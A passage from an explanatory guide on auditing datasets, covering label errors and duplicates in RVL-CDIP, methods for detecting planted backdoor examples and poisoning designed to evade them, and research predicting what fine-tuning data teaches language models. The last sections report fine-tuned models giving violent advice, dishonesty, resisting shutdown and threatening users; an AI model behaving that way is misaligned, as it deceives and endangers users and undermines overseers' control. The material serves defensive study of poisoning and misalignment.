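Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, looked for all of these faults in one widely used dataset. RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, such as letter, memo and invoice, with 320,000 pages for training, 40,000 for validation (comparing versions of a model during development) and 40,000 for testing. The pages come from records that US lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release. The best published accuracy is 98.8%, which would suggest the task is almost solved.

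The dataset's creators had never defined the categories, so Larson and Leach wrote definitions before judging any labels. Annotators then compared every page with the definition of its category, and the project leader rechecked every label they marked wrong or doubtful. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong, because 5.2% of all pages fitted no category, 3.8% belonged in a different one, and 1.5% fitted more than one. The error rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters, and 84% of the letters that received a new label were really memos. A model that agrees with 98.8% of the original labels must reproduce most of the wrong ones. The exact error rate depends on the new definitions, and another team might define letters and memos differently.

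The search for duplicates had two stages. The first used embeddings to pick the ten most similar training pages for each test page. The second compared each pair in detail, requiring at least 100 matching visual points and a minimum similarity between the texts. By this measure, 35.2% of test pages had a near-duplicate in the training set. The share was 82.2% for product specifications and 2.0% for file folders. On 1,472 pairs judged by hand, the detailed comparison made no false matches and found 82.9% of the true ones. All of those pairs came from the first stage, so the 82.9% does not account for duplicates that the embeddings missed.

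They also counted two copies of the same form as near-duplicates even when different details were filled in. This is reasonable because the task is to recognise the document type, but it would be too broad if the task were to read the details.

Removing the test pages with duplicates lowered the scores of models trained on RVL-CDIP by 1.8 to 4.2 points. Because the remaining pages might have been harder, models that had never trained on RVL-CDIP served as a control. Scores for six of these changed by −0.6 to +1.4 points, which suggests that the trained models had benefited from the duplicates. The control was not perfect, because the scores of four large language models that read the extracted text changed by −2.6 to +0.3 points.

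About 92% of the pages carry an identification code used to track evidence in the lawsuits, and these codes created the shortcut. A classifier that received only information about the codes, such as their position, format and first few characters, identified the category 69% of the time, compared with about 6% for random guessing. File names alone gave almost the same result, 68.8%. Pages with nearby numbers often belong to the same category, perhaps because companies kept similar documents in the same files.

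Erasing the codes from the test pages showed that models had learned to use them. One published model, Donut, fell from 95.2% to 84.2%, and seven image classifiers lost 3.1 to 4.8 points. Of the six models never trained on the dataset, five improved slightly and one lost 0.6 points, all on folder covers that were almost blank without their codes. The codes mostly helped models reproduce labels that the page itself did not support. The seven image classifiers lost 11.6 to 18.3 points on pages that fitted no category, fitted several or had doubtful labels, but only 2.2 to 3.6 points on the rest.

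### Why confident learning missed most of the errors

Larson and Leach ran confident learning on the 40,000 test pages, using probabilities from eleven models. It estimated that 2.0% to 6.0% of the labels were wrong, compared with 11.8% in the human review, including doubtful cases. It found only 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels, depending on the model. Between 40% and 57% of the pages it flagged had a wrong label.

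None of the models had trained on the test pages, so they could not have memorised isolated mistakes in those labels. But they had trained on 320,000 other pages with the same kinds of mistakes. If many memos with a certain layout are labelled "letter", a model learns to give "letter" a high probability on new memos with that layout. Confident learning counts this as evidence that the label is right, so it can miss consistent mistakes even when the predictions are out-of-sample.

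The models' predictions support this explanation. On the 1,166 relabeled test pages, LayoutLMv3 predicted the old label 75.8% of the time and the corrected one only 15.7%. It was the most accurate of the eleven models on the original labels, but confident learning found the fewest errors when it used LayoutLMv3's probabilities. A more accurate proxy model is therefore not always better for finding errors.

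Confident learning did little better on faulty pages that had a correct category, finding 11.1% to 26.1% of those errors. Its poor results were therefore probably not mainly due to the many faulty pages that fitted no category, for which the models had no better label to suggest.

Larson and Leach conclude that such tools work for finding occasional mistakes but fail where nobody has defined the categories, though they note that their evidence comes from one dataset. The tools probably also miss some poisoning. In the red-square attack described earlier, every image with the square had the same label. A model trained on three quarters of the data would learn that rule, so its predictions would match the planted labels in the remaining quarter.

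### Repairing everything at once

The three repairs affect accuracy in different directions. The table shows the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, for three of the 13 models that Larson and Leach retrained. AlexNet classifies a page from its image, BERT from its text, and LayoutLM from the text and its position on the page.

| Repair | AlexNet | BERT | LayoutLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the labels | +3.5 | +3.3 | +3.3 |
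| Erase the codes | −0.8 | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| Remove duplicated test pages | −3.5 | −3.0 | −2.4 |
| Sum of the three | −0.8 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| All three together | +0.9 | +1.1 | +1.8 |

With everything repaired, the 13 models scored 0.9 to 2.9 points higher than on the original dataset, and the most accurate reached 96.5%. Every model scored 1.2 to 1.8 points higher than the sum of the three separate effects would predict, so adding those effects to a published score would not correct it accurately. The main reason is that test pages without duplicates had more wrong or doubtful labels (13.1%) than pages with duplicates (9.4%). Part of the accuracy that models lost when duplicates were removed was therefore due to wrong labels, and correcting the labels restored that part.

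The small overall change also understates how much the wrong labels had harmed the models. Larson and Leach collected 1,002 mostly newer pages from other sources. Training on corrected labels raised LayoutLMv3's accuracy on these pages from 83.7% to 97.2%, mostly because it became much better at recognising handwritten documents. The seven image classifiers gained 10.0 to 15.7 points. The new pages follow the same definitions as the corrected labels, which may account for some of the gain.

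RVL-CDIP contains only images, so anyone training a text model must choose software to extract the words. In the audit, switching from a free program to a commercial one raised accuracy by 4.1 to 8.3 points, while successive versions of LayoutLM differ by less than one point. The audit also found sensitive personal information on 15,956 pages, including 2,342 US Social Security numbers. Four automatic detectors missed between 3% and 30% of the documents with Social Security numbers.

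### Cost and cheaper checks

The label review took seven annotators about two years, and few other projects could commit that much labor. Larson and Leach recommend starting with the dataset's history, because it suggests what to look for. Here, the lawsuits explain the stamped codes, the repeated scans, and the labels added long after the documents were written.

They also recommend measuring duplication separately in the validation and test sets, which takes almost no extra work. The similar rates in RVL-CDIP, 35.4% and 35.2%, suggest that the duplicates were spread throughout the collection before anyone split it, so another random split would not help. Third, they suggest testing a model that has never trained on the dataset, as they did to separate the effect of duplicates and codes from the difficulty of the pages. They add that checking for faults while building a dataset takes far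 less effort than auditing it afterwards.

A tester who only needs to know the error rate can also check a sample. In earlier work, Larson and colleagues had examined 1,000 training pages from each category and estimated that 9.8% of the labels were wrong or incomplete. The full review of the training set found 10.45%, so reading 5% of the pages had come within one percentage point. For a simple random sample of n examples with an error rate p, the 95% margin of error is roughly

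1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 1,000 examples and an error rate of 10%, the margin of error is about 1.9 percentage points either way. This margin is accurate only if the people checking the sample know the right answers, so they need clear definitions of the categories. Checking a sample shows roughly how common wrong labels are, but leaves most of them in place.

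## Screening a dataset for planted examples

Checks for wrong labels can miss planted examples, so most screening methods look for a group of examples that share something unusual, such as a rare phrase or a region of the embedding space. Each example in the group may look acceptable by itself. The methods differ in whether they need class labels, a model trained on the suspect data, clean data for comparison, or an estimate of how much of the data is poisoned.

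### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, start from the idea that a backdoored model can give two examples the same label for different reasons. Suppose an attacker puts a sticker on photographs of stop signs and labels them "speed limit". The model classifies real speed-limit signs by what such signs look like, but it classifies the planted ones by the features of a stop sign together with the sticker. The two groups should therefore have different embeddings, even though their labels match. The procedure has five steps:

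1. Train a model on the suspect dataset.
2. Record an embedding for each training example from the model's last hidden layer, just before its output.
3. Sort the embeddings by class label and compress each one to about ten numbers.
4. Split each class in two with k-means, a standard algorithm that puts each point in the cluster with the nearest centre.
5. Decide whether either cluster consists of planted examples.

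The last step is the hardest because k-means returns two clusters even when a class is clean. The simplest rule is to flag a cluster if its share of the class is no larger than the share the tester thinks an attacker could have planted. In the experiments, most clean classes split fairly evenly, but two split 70 to 30. The rule could therefore flag clean examples if the tester allows for a poison share as high as 30%.

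Another rule uses the silhouette score, which measures how well the two clusters are separated. For each point, a is the average distance to the other points in its cluster and b is the average distance to the points in the other cluster. The score is the average of

(b − a) / max(a, b)

over all points. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, above which a class is suspect. Clean classes scored at most 0.11 and most poisoned ones at least 0.13, but a class of warning signs scored 0.09 both with and without poison.

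The most reliable rule also required the most computation. The tester removes one cluster, trains a new model on the remaining data, and uses it to classify the removed examples. If l of them receive their recorded label and p receive the most common other label, a ratio l/p below 1 suggests that the cluster is poisoned. The ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones. The most common other label also suggests which class the planted examples came from.

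With 10% of the handwritten digits in each class poisoned, the clustering separated planted from clean examples with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels instead was 58.6% accurate. The method also worked on traffic signs, film reviews, and a class that combined the digits 7, 8 and 9, where ordinary differences between the digits could have been mistaken for poisoning.

In all of these tests, planted examples made up roughly 10% or more of the affected class. If they made up only 0.1%, k-means would probably split the class by some ordinary difference, such as light and dark backgrounds, and leave the planted examples inside a much larger cluster.

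### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each example a score instead of splitting the class in two. Their method also begins by training a model on the suspect data and computing embeddings. For each class, it subtracts the average embedding and finds the direction in which the remaining vectors vary most. A planted group far from the rest can account for much of that variation, so its members should lie far out along this direction. The score of example xᵢ is

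τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

where R(xᵢ) is its embedding, R̄ is the class average, and v is the direction of greatest variation, scaled to length 1. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

Here is an invented class of six examples, each with an embedding of two numbers. Example 6 is planted. The class average is (3, 3), and the direction of greatest variation is (0.8, 0.6).

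| Example | Embedding | Minus the average | Projection onto v | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2.0, 3.5) | (−1.0, 0.5) | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | (3.2, 1.9) | (0.2, −1.1) | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | (0.6, 3.7) | (−2.4, 0.7) | −1.5 | 2.25 |
| 4 | (3.0, 0.5) | (0.0, −2.5) | −1.5 | 2.25 |
| 5 | (2.2, 2.4) | (−0.8, −0.6) | −1.0 | 1.00 |
| 6 | (7.0, 6.0) | (4.0, 3.0) | 5.0 | 25.00 |

The tester must supply an upper limit on the number of planted examples. The method then removes 1.5 times that many examples from each class, starting with the highest scores, and trains a new model on the rest. Here, a limit of one means removing two examples (1.5 rounded up), which are example 6 and one clean example.

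On a large dataset, the method can remove many clean images. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of 5,000 training images. If an attacker adds 250 images to one class and the tester sets the limit at exactly 250, the method removes 375 images from every class. At least 3,500 of the 3,750 removed images are clean, so the precision is at most 6.7%. This may be acceptable for training a safe model when data is plentiful, but removal is only weak evidence that somebody planted an image.

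In 18 experiments with 500 planted images, at most seven remained after one round of removal. With 250 planted images, between 0 and 57 remained. Even with 57 left, the retrained model gave the attacker's label to only 2.0% of test images with the trigger, compared with 1.2% for a model trained on clean data. Like activation clustering, the method failed on raw pixels.

Tran and colleagues also prove a condition under which the scores separate the two groups. If planted examples make up a share ε of the class, and neither group's variance exceeds σ² in any direction, it is enough that

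‖μ_clean − μ_planted‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where the left side is the squared distance between the two group averages. At a share of 10%, the averages must be about 7.7σ apart, but at 0.1%, they must be about 77σ apart. The constant 6 is not the smallest possible, and the method can work when the condition fails. Still, the formula shows why a small group is harder to find, as it needs to lie farther away to affect the direction of greatest variation.

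Later attacks exposed weaknesses in the method. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it on classes of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The researchers specified which class to examine and let the method flag 135 images. For most pairs of classes, it found none of the poisoned images, and at best it found about half. Researchers still use and adjust the method, for instance in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which applies it to models trained on computer code.

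### Screening text with an existing language model

Both 2018 methods require training a model on the suspect data before screening it. *PKAD* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by taking embeddings from an existing language model, Gemma-7B. The method works on text with class labels and has two stages.

The first stage looks for labels that don't match the text. A language model computes a different embedding at each of its layers, and the method chooses the layer that best separates the classes. It then measures the distance d_c(x) from each text x to the centre of each class c, allowing for how widely that class spreads in different directions. If the nearest class is not the recorded label y, the text is suspect, and the size of the mismatch is

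m(x) = d_y(x) − min_c d_c(x)

Suppose a sports article is labeled "world news", and its distances are 9 from "world news" and 4 from "sports". Its mismatch is the difference, 5. An article on the border between the two classes might have distances of 6 and 5.5, and a mismatch of only 0.5. The method treats the texts with the largest mismatches as probably poisoned and those that match their labels as clean, and leaves the others undecided.

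A large mismatch could also come from an accidental labelling mistake, so the second stage looks for something the suspects share, such as an inserted phrase or an unusual style. It fits a boundary between the suspect and clean embeddings, uses it to reclassify the entire dataset, and adds any new suspects to the poisoned group. It repeats this until the group stops changing.

To test PKAD, a method for finding planted texts, researchers poisoned 2% of a collection of news articles and a collection of questions by inserting a word, inserting a sentence, changing the sentence structure, or changing the style. PKAD's F1 score for finding the planted texts was between 82% and 99.9%. An earlier method, CUBE, which trains a model on the suspect data, scored 55% to 87% on the news articles and at most 5% on the questions. After screening with PKAD, the attacks succeeded at most 2.6% of the time,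 and accuracy on clean text fell by about one percentage point or less.

An outside model helps because it has not learned the attacker's rule from the suspect dataset. But the class centres still come from that dataset, so a large group of planted examples could shift them. The first stage also depends on the planted examples having wrong labels, and the paper leaves attacks with plausible labels to future work.

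### Word statistics and language-model judges

Fine-tuning data often has no class labels, only questions and free-form responses. A tester can instead cluster the responses by their words. A common method is to count the words in each response, give more weight to words that occur in few responses, and group responses with similar weighted counts. For each cluster, the tester then lists the words that are unusually common and reads a sample of the responses.

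In the film-review experiment with activation clustering, a person could see the problem from such a list without knowing the trigger beforehand, although the clusters there came from embeddings. In the negative reviews, the larger cluster had typical words such as "bad" and "dull". The smaller one, with 479 reviews, had "good", "fun" and the made-up signature used as the trigger.

If the tester has a clean reference set, comparing word frequencies is simpler still. The score for a word w is

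ratio(w) = (share of suspect examples containing w) / (share of reference examples containing w)

The imaginary customer-service company has 3,000 customer submissions to screen and 12,000 staff examples to use as a reference. If "refund" occurs in 1,500 submissions and 6,000 staff examples, it appears in half of each set, so its ratio is 1. If a strange word occurs in 300 submissions and no staff examples, the tester can count it as occurring once in the reference set to avoid dividing by zero, which gives a ratio of 1,200. A high ratio can also have an innocent cause, such as a new product that staff have not yet written about. A trigger made of common words may not have a high ratio.

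A language model can also judge whether each example looks suspicious. In *Phantom Transfer*, one version of the judge first reads 1,000 examples to identify suspicious themes, then removes examples that match them. The paper found that judging and word-frequency checks stopped standard poisoning attacks. A judge needs no labels or clean data, but it reads examples one at a time in the final step, so it can miss a pattern visible only across many of them.

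### The test on crowdsourced fine-tuning data

Furukawa and Oprea tested ten filters on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 ordinary mathematics questions and answers. Nine of the filters applied one of three methods for finding unusual text to the questions alone, the answers alone, or both together. The tenth was a language model that judged whether each example was relevant, responsive, safe and respectful of privacy. They set the first nine to flag 2% of the examples after removing duplicates, which matches the true poison share, a figure that a tester would not normally know.

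| Filter | Text examined | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | Answers | 0.369 | 0.388 | 0.378 |
| CVDD | Questions and answers | 0.136 | 0.143 | 0.139 |
| DATE | Questions | 0.020 | 0.400 | 0.038 |
| Language-model judge | Questions and answers | 0.017 | 0.041 | 0.024 |
| SIK | Answers | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

The best filter, CVDD, learns what normal text in the dataset looks like and flags text that differs from it. It missed 61% of the poisoned answers, and 63% of the answers it flagged were harmless. It scored far better on answers alone than on questions and answers together. The other five filters found no poisoned examples.

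Poisoned examples made up about 2% of the mixture, so randomly flagging 2% of it would give a precision and recall of about 0.02. SIK therefore did no better than chance on the answers. The judge's precision of 0.017 was slightly below chance.

These results differ sharply from those of PKAD, where the poison share was also 2%. PKAD's planted texts had wrong labels and shared a trigger or a style. Furukawa and Oprea's poisoned examples looked like ordinary questions and answers on the right subject, and they had no class labels for the text to contradict. A filter's score on obvious triggers is therefore weak evidence of how well it will find poison like theirs.

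### Agreement between several rankings

A tester who doesn't know how much of a dataset is poisoned still has to decide how much to remove. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *TraceGuard* for datasets of image-text pairs. They argue that planted examples must influence training together to change the model, so they should leave some shared pattern in the dataset even if each pair looks plausible.

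The method uses existing models to compute embeddings for the images and texts, then measures six features of each pair:

- how similar its text is to the texts of the ten most similar images
- how similar its image is to the images of the ten most similar texts
- how much the result changes when it looks for related examples through images first or through text first
- how much closer the pair is to its neighbours in one medium than in the other
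- how common its most frequent short phrase is in the dataset
- how much better its text would fit those of similar images if one phrase were removed

Each feature can be extreme for harmless reasons. For instance, many captions contain the same common phrase, and an unusual photograph may have few close neighbours. The method therefore combines the features into five rankings and gives each example an agreement count from 0 to 5, which is the number of rankings in which it is in the top 10%.

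To decide how much to remove, the method chooses one of the rankings and considers its top p of the dataset, for several values of p. It calculates the contrast c, which is the average agreement count inside that group minus the average outside it. Among groups with a contrast of at least 1, it chooses the one with the largest value of

p × (c − 2)

Suppose the contrast is 3.9 for the top 5%, 3.5 for the top 10%, and 2.1 for the top 20%. The corresponding values are 0.095, 0.15, and 0.02, so the method chooses the top 10%, which has the highest value. Before removing any examples, it also checks whether a phrase that is common among the suspects but rare elsewhere defines a better group. This can add planted examples that ranked too low and drop clean ones that ranked too high.

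Across 19 attack set-ups, the method removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. The strongest competing filter, which checks whether an image and its text match, removed 46.9% of the poisoned examples and 23.0% of the clean ones. The variable cut-off contributed to the result. In five of the attacks, when a fixed 5% of the data was removed instead, the attack still succeeded in 59% to 100% of cases, compared with at most 3.2% for the full method.

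Even when the filter caught most of the poison, the examples it missed were sometimes enough to teach the model the attacker's behaviour. In one set-up, the filter removed 91.3% of the poison, but the attack's success rate after training was 94.0%, compared with 93.1% without filtering. In a separate control experiment, removing only the poison that the filter had detected left the attack with a 79% success rate, while removing all the poison reduced it to 1.6%.

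The method also discarded 5% to 10% of the data in clean datasets from a single source and 20% of the data in a clean dataset from mixed sources. For one attack that it otherwise caught completely, it missed the poison at all four tested shares below 5%. Its high average therefore does not apply to a dataset in which an attacker controls, say, one pair in a thousand.

### What each method needs

Some detectors need known examples of poison. In *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, Gupta and Passerone (2026) train ordinary classifiers to distinguish the embeddings of clean images from those of images altered by known attacks. They tested this on 176,200 images and three attacks. A support vector machine, which fits a boundary with a wide gap between two groups, worked best. They propose adding another detector to cover a new attack, which requires first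 collecting or creating examples of that attack.

| Method | Data | Model | Clean reference set | Poison share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | Examples with class labels | Trained on the suspect data | Optional, for setting the silhouette threshold | Upper limit, if flagging by cluster size |
| Spectral signatures | Examples with class labels | Trained on the suspect data | No | Upper limit |
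| PKAD | Text with class labels | Existing language model | No | Cut-off for the first stage |
| Word-frequency comparison | Any text | None | Yes | No, but needs a threshold |
| Language-model judge | Any text | Existing language model | No | No |
| TraceGuard | Images paired with text | Existing image and text models | No | No |
| Gupta and Passerone's classifiers | Images | Existing embedding model and a trained classifier | Yes, plus known poison | No |

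The word-frequency comparison and the language-model judge are the easiest methods for the customer-service company to apply, because the company's questions and answers have no class labels. If the supplier's 5,000 answers are slanted, the problem may be their overall effect rather than a small group of strange examples. Other methods predict what a model would learn from a whole dataset, without trying to sort good examples from bad.

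The Alan Turing Institute's online guide *Data Poisoning Detection* warns that detectors may remove legitimate but unusual examples and make the data less diverse. When poison is rare, most flagged examples may be clean, so it is safer to inspect them than to assume they are poisoned.

### Poison that does not stand apart

Activation clustering and spectral signatures assume that poisoned and clean examples occupy different parts of the embedding space. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, confirmed that this holds for a wide range of existing attacks. They suggest that the examples separate because the model may learn a signal for the trigger so strong that it outweighs the other features, or may learn the trigger as a separate shortcut that has little to do with the main task.

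Qi and colleagues designed poisoning that kept poisoned and clean examples from separating, and detectors that rely on that separation performed poorly against it. The attack still worked, and accuracy on ordinary images barely fell. The attacker controlled only a small part of the training data and had no control over training. If one of these detectors finds nothing, the dataset may still contain poisoning designed to evade it.

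*TraceGuard* measures patterns that an attack needs in order to work, so hiding them should weaken the attack. Its own tests against informed attackers gave mixed results. In one case, the attacker reduced the filter's recall to 1%, but the attack then succeeded only 8% of the time even without a filter, down from 87%. In another, recall fell to 12.7%, and the attack succeeded 16.5% of the time after filtering, up from 1.6%.

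*Phantom Transfer* found poisoning that survived all 11 data-level defences it tested, including activation clustering and spectral signatures.

### Planted triggers and natural features

Khaddaj and colleagues used examples of a hat and a tennis ball to show that a trigger can look like a natural feature. Even a perfect search for unusual patterns would face this problem. If a detector flagged every such feature, it would flag ordinary pictures of tennis balls, but if it ignored features that look natural, it could miss a planted hat.

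Existing defences rely on different assumptions, each of which can fail. Some assume that planted examples are separated from clean ones in the embeddings. Others assume that the trigger is small or has a certain shape, but a trigger such as a hat need not be either. Others assume that planted examples do not help the model classify clean ones, but correctly labelled planted examples can. Defences that offer certificates assume that the features a model needs occur in more examples than an attacker can change, but many useful features are rare.

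*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports a test of activation clustering on models that nobody had attacked. The researchers found natural triggers in these models and applied the method to sets of images with and without them. The silhouette scores overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher than sets containing triggered images, so the method's threshold could not separate the two.

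Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be a model's average output for the correct recorded label on examples with a certain feature, when exactly k other examples with that feature are in the training set. The feature's strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more example changes the output. A picture of a rare dog breed may help the model a great deal with that breed, while another picture containing grass changes little. Their detector looks for the examples that share the strongest feature and removes them.

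There is a practical reason to assume that the planted trigger is stronger than any natural feature. If a natural feature were stronger, an attacker could use it as a trigger instead, so there would be no reason to remove only the planted one. Under this assumption, a detection shows only that the flagged examples contain a feature that strongly controls the model's answer. The tester still has to find out whether anyone planted it.

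### Provable detection and its assumptions

Esfandiari and colleagues argue that an effective attack can be detected if the tester has clean data for comparison. Their test trains one model on data known to be clean and another on the suspect data, then checks whether any label for an input is plausible under both models.

To judge plausibility, the test gives each label a score for how badly it fits the input. It then computes a p-value, roughly the share of reference examples whose labels fit at least as badly. A p-value of 0.02 means that the label fits worse than almost all the others. If p₁(y) and p₂(y) are the p-values for label y under the two models, the test calculates

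p∩ = max_y min(p₁(y), p₂(y))

A low result means that no label is plausible under both.

Suppose somebody planted images of military jets with a small coloured square and the label "airliner". For a new picture of a jet with the square, the clean model might give "jet" a p-value of 0.60 and "airliner" 0.01, while the suspect model gives them 0.02 and 0.70. The lower p-value is 0.02 for "jet" and 0.01 for "airliner", and p∩ is the larger of these two, 0.02. This is below the threshold of 0.05, so the test flags the picture.

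If the two datasets were independent, and the order of examples within each carried no information, the chance of a result at or below a threshold ε would be at most 1 − (1 − ε)², or 9.75% for ε = 0.05. An attack that makes such results common therefore leaves statistical evidence.

The proof depends heavily on how Esfandiari and colleagues define an effective attack. The suspect model must rate only the attacker's label as plausible when the trigger is present, and the clean model must rate that label as implausible. Disagreement between the models follows almost directly from this definition. The definition may exclude attacks that only make the model more likely to choose a label, and attacks that add correctly labelled examples to create a misleading association. The theory also covers only a fixed set of labels, not free-form text.

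In experiments with patches on small images (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs, the test's error rates were close to those of the best earlier method. The share of poisoned images it missed was 1.2 percentage points higher on the traffic signs and 0.5 points lower on CIFAR-10. The researchers used 500 poisoned and 500 clean images that they had kept out of training. On CIFAR-10, the test flagged 9.8% of the images with a patch even when the training set contained no poison, so a few flagged images would not prove that an attack had affected the model.

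This result does not contradict Khaddaj and colleagues, because they consider a tester with one dataset and no outside information about it. A clean reference set supplies that information. If the tester has an exact earlier copy of the same dataset, comparing hashes finds the changed examples more directly. The test is more useful when new data arrives from a source that used to be clean. The tester still needs inputs that contain the trigger, which could come from holding back part of the suspect data. But if only a few hundred of a million examples are planted, a small held-back sample may contain none.

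## Predicting what a fine-tuning dataset will teach a language model

A fine-tuning dataset can change a model's behaviour even when it has no unusual group of examples that screening could find, because training combines the small effects of thousands of examples. In that case, the tester has to predict how the model will behave after training on the whole dataset, including in conversations unrelated to the data.

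### Effects that no single example shows

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training a model to behave badly in one narrow task can make it behave badly in general. They call this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against the developers' intentions. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write code with security holes. According to Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary (2026) of their later paper in *Nature*, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. Some answers contained violent advice, and one included the claim that AI should enslave humanity.

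A programmer who read the examples could find the security holes, but nothing in the insecure code suggests that a model trained on it will start giving violent advice. According to the English summary from Nature Asia, it is unclear how the behaviour spreads from one task to another.

Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from examples that even an expert would find nothing wrong with. For instance, researchers tell a "teacher" model to prefer owls and have it continue lists of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on those lists then also prefers owls, though no list mentions an animal. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) note in *Homeopathic Learning* that in Cloud's experiments the trait passed on only if teacher and student started from the same model. *Phantom Transfer* applies a related idea to ordinary questions and answers.

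This gives testers another reason to record where their data came from. If the customer-service company's assistant and its supplier's model came from the same open model, the supplier's answers could pass on traits unrelated to customer service.

Training also had an unintended side effect in a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Opus 4.8, reports that training Opus 4.7 in business skills and in standing up to hostile AI agents "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty", so Anthropic removed this training. Opus 4.8 did not show the same misbehaviour in a simulation where the model runs a vending-machine business for a year, but it fell for scams more easily and negotiated worse deals. Starting from $500, it finished with $2,992 at the highest effort setting, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. Removing training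 that has a harmful side effect can therefore also weaken useful skills.

Anthropic refers to "training environments" rather than a dataset, so Opus 4.7 may have learned from practising tasks instead of from fixed examples. Researchers have mostly tested prediction methods on fixed examples, so it is unclear whether they would have caught this case.

### How well readers predict side effects

In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) at the research lab Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley tested how well people can predict what a dataset will teach a model by reading the data. They used 64 datasets of about 150 questions and answers each. Each dataset made a model more likely to show at least one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, threatening the user, or talking as if it lived in the nineteenth century.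 Twenty-one machine-learning researchers made 168 guesses about which behaviour a dataset would cause, not counting four people who were excluded for failing an attention check.

Many of the datasets caused several of the behaviours, so a guess counted as correct if it named any behaviour the dataset caused. Random guessing would score 50% under this rule. The researchers scored 63%, and a frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 86%.

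The scoring rule favours repeating a common answer. About 67% of the datasets made a model more likely to resist shutdown, so a participant could have scored about 67% by always giving that answer, without reading the datasets. GPT-5.6 Sol often gave this answer when it missed the behaviour a dataset was chosen for. When only the chosen behaviour counted as correct, the researchers scored 21% and GPT-5.6 Sol 57%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

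A tester would usually have a harder job than the participants, who knew that every dataset had an effect and had only eight options to choose from. But the datasets came from a collection of surprising cases, so the effects of ordinary data may be easier to predict.

A tester can also fine-tune a small proxy model on the dataset and see what changes. Ye and colleagues used a model with 1.7 billion parameters to identify the effects in their full collection of 6,575 datasets. Of these datasets, 72% also had the intended effect on all five other models they tried, the largest with 14 billion parameters. The share was only 53% for datasets whose effect three AI auditors had all failed to pick from a list. A small trial run is therefore less reliable when auditors can't identify the effect, which is when a tester most needs it. Some datasets also didn't produce their effect again when the team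 repeated the fine-tuning on the same model, so one trial run may not be enough.

### Alignment Forecasting

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, try to improve on plain reading by combining it with records of earlier fine-tuning runs. Their method estimates the probability that training a given model on a given dataset will make a given failure more common. They consider 16 failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and resisting oversight. The method has five steps:

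1. An AI auditor searches the dataset, reads 100 to 200 of its 1,000 examples, and writes a short report on any harmful patterns and how common they are.
2. An AI reader uses the report to score how consistently the data pushes a model towards each failure.
3. The highest of these scores becomes a measure of how strongly the data pushes towards bad behaviour in general.
4. The tester looks up how often the failure appeared after earlier fine-tuning runs, and measures how often the target model already shows it.
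5. A logistic regression, a standard formula for turning several numbers into a probability, combines the four results.

The formula is

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

z = w₀ + w₁ × (past rate of this failure) + w₂ × (push towards this failure) + w₃ × (strongest push towards any failure) + w₄ × (model's rate before training)

where the weights w come from fitting the formula to earlier runs. Of the two scores from the auditor's report, the fitted formula relied almost entirely on the strongest push towards any failure. This is consistent with emergent misalignment, in which data that is bad in one way causes failures of other kinds.

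To find out what really happened after each run, the researchers asked the model 200 multiple-choice questions per failure, 20 times each, and counted how often it chose the misaligned answer. An increase had to be statistically significant. It also had to exceed

μ + Kσ

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the change in the same model after six harmless fine-tuning runs. They chose K for each model so that harmless data would cross the line at most 5% of the time. The customer-service company could set its own failure threshold this way. Its specification uses a rise of 5 percentage points, but a few runs on harmless data would show whether its assistant's answers drift by that much anyway.

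Chen and colleagues fitted the formula on 12 weaker models and tested it on five stronger ones, using nine datasets left out of the fitting. This split imitates the situation of a developer who knows how older data affected older models and wants a forecast for a new model and new data. The failure became more common in 95 of the 426 test cases (22%).

The method's forecasts had an AUROC of 0.801. AUROC is the chance that a case where the failure increased gets a higher forecast than a case where it did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The 17 frontier models that only read a sample of the data and gave a probability scored between 0.48 and 0.653.

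One frontier model did much better when the researchers gave it the method's four numbers, reaching 0.785. It ranked the cases almost as well as the formula did, but its probabilities were much less accurate. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened (0 or 1), was 0.206, compared with 0.134 for the formula. Lower is better, and forecasting 22% for every case would have scored about 0.17. On a version of the test in which half the cases had an increase, the formula classified only 69.7% correctly.

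These results seem to conflict with the 86% that a frontier model scored in the Transluce test because the tasks were different. In the Transluce test, the model had to pick, from eight behaviours, one that the dataset would cause, and a typical dataset caused about half of the eight. For the results above, the model had to judge one named failure at a time, and in most cases the right forecast was that nothing would change.

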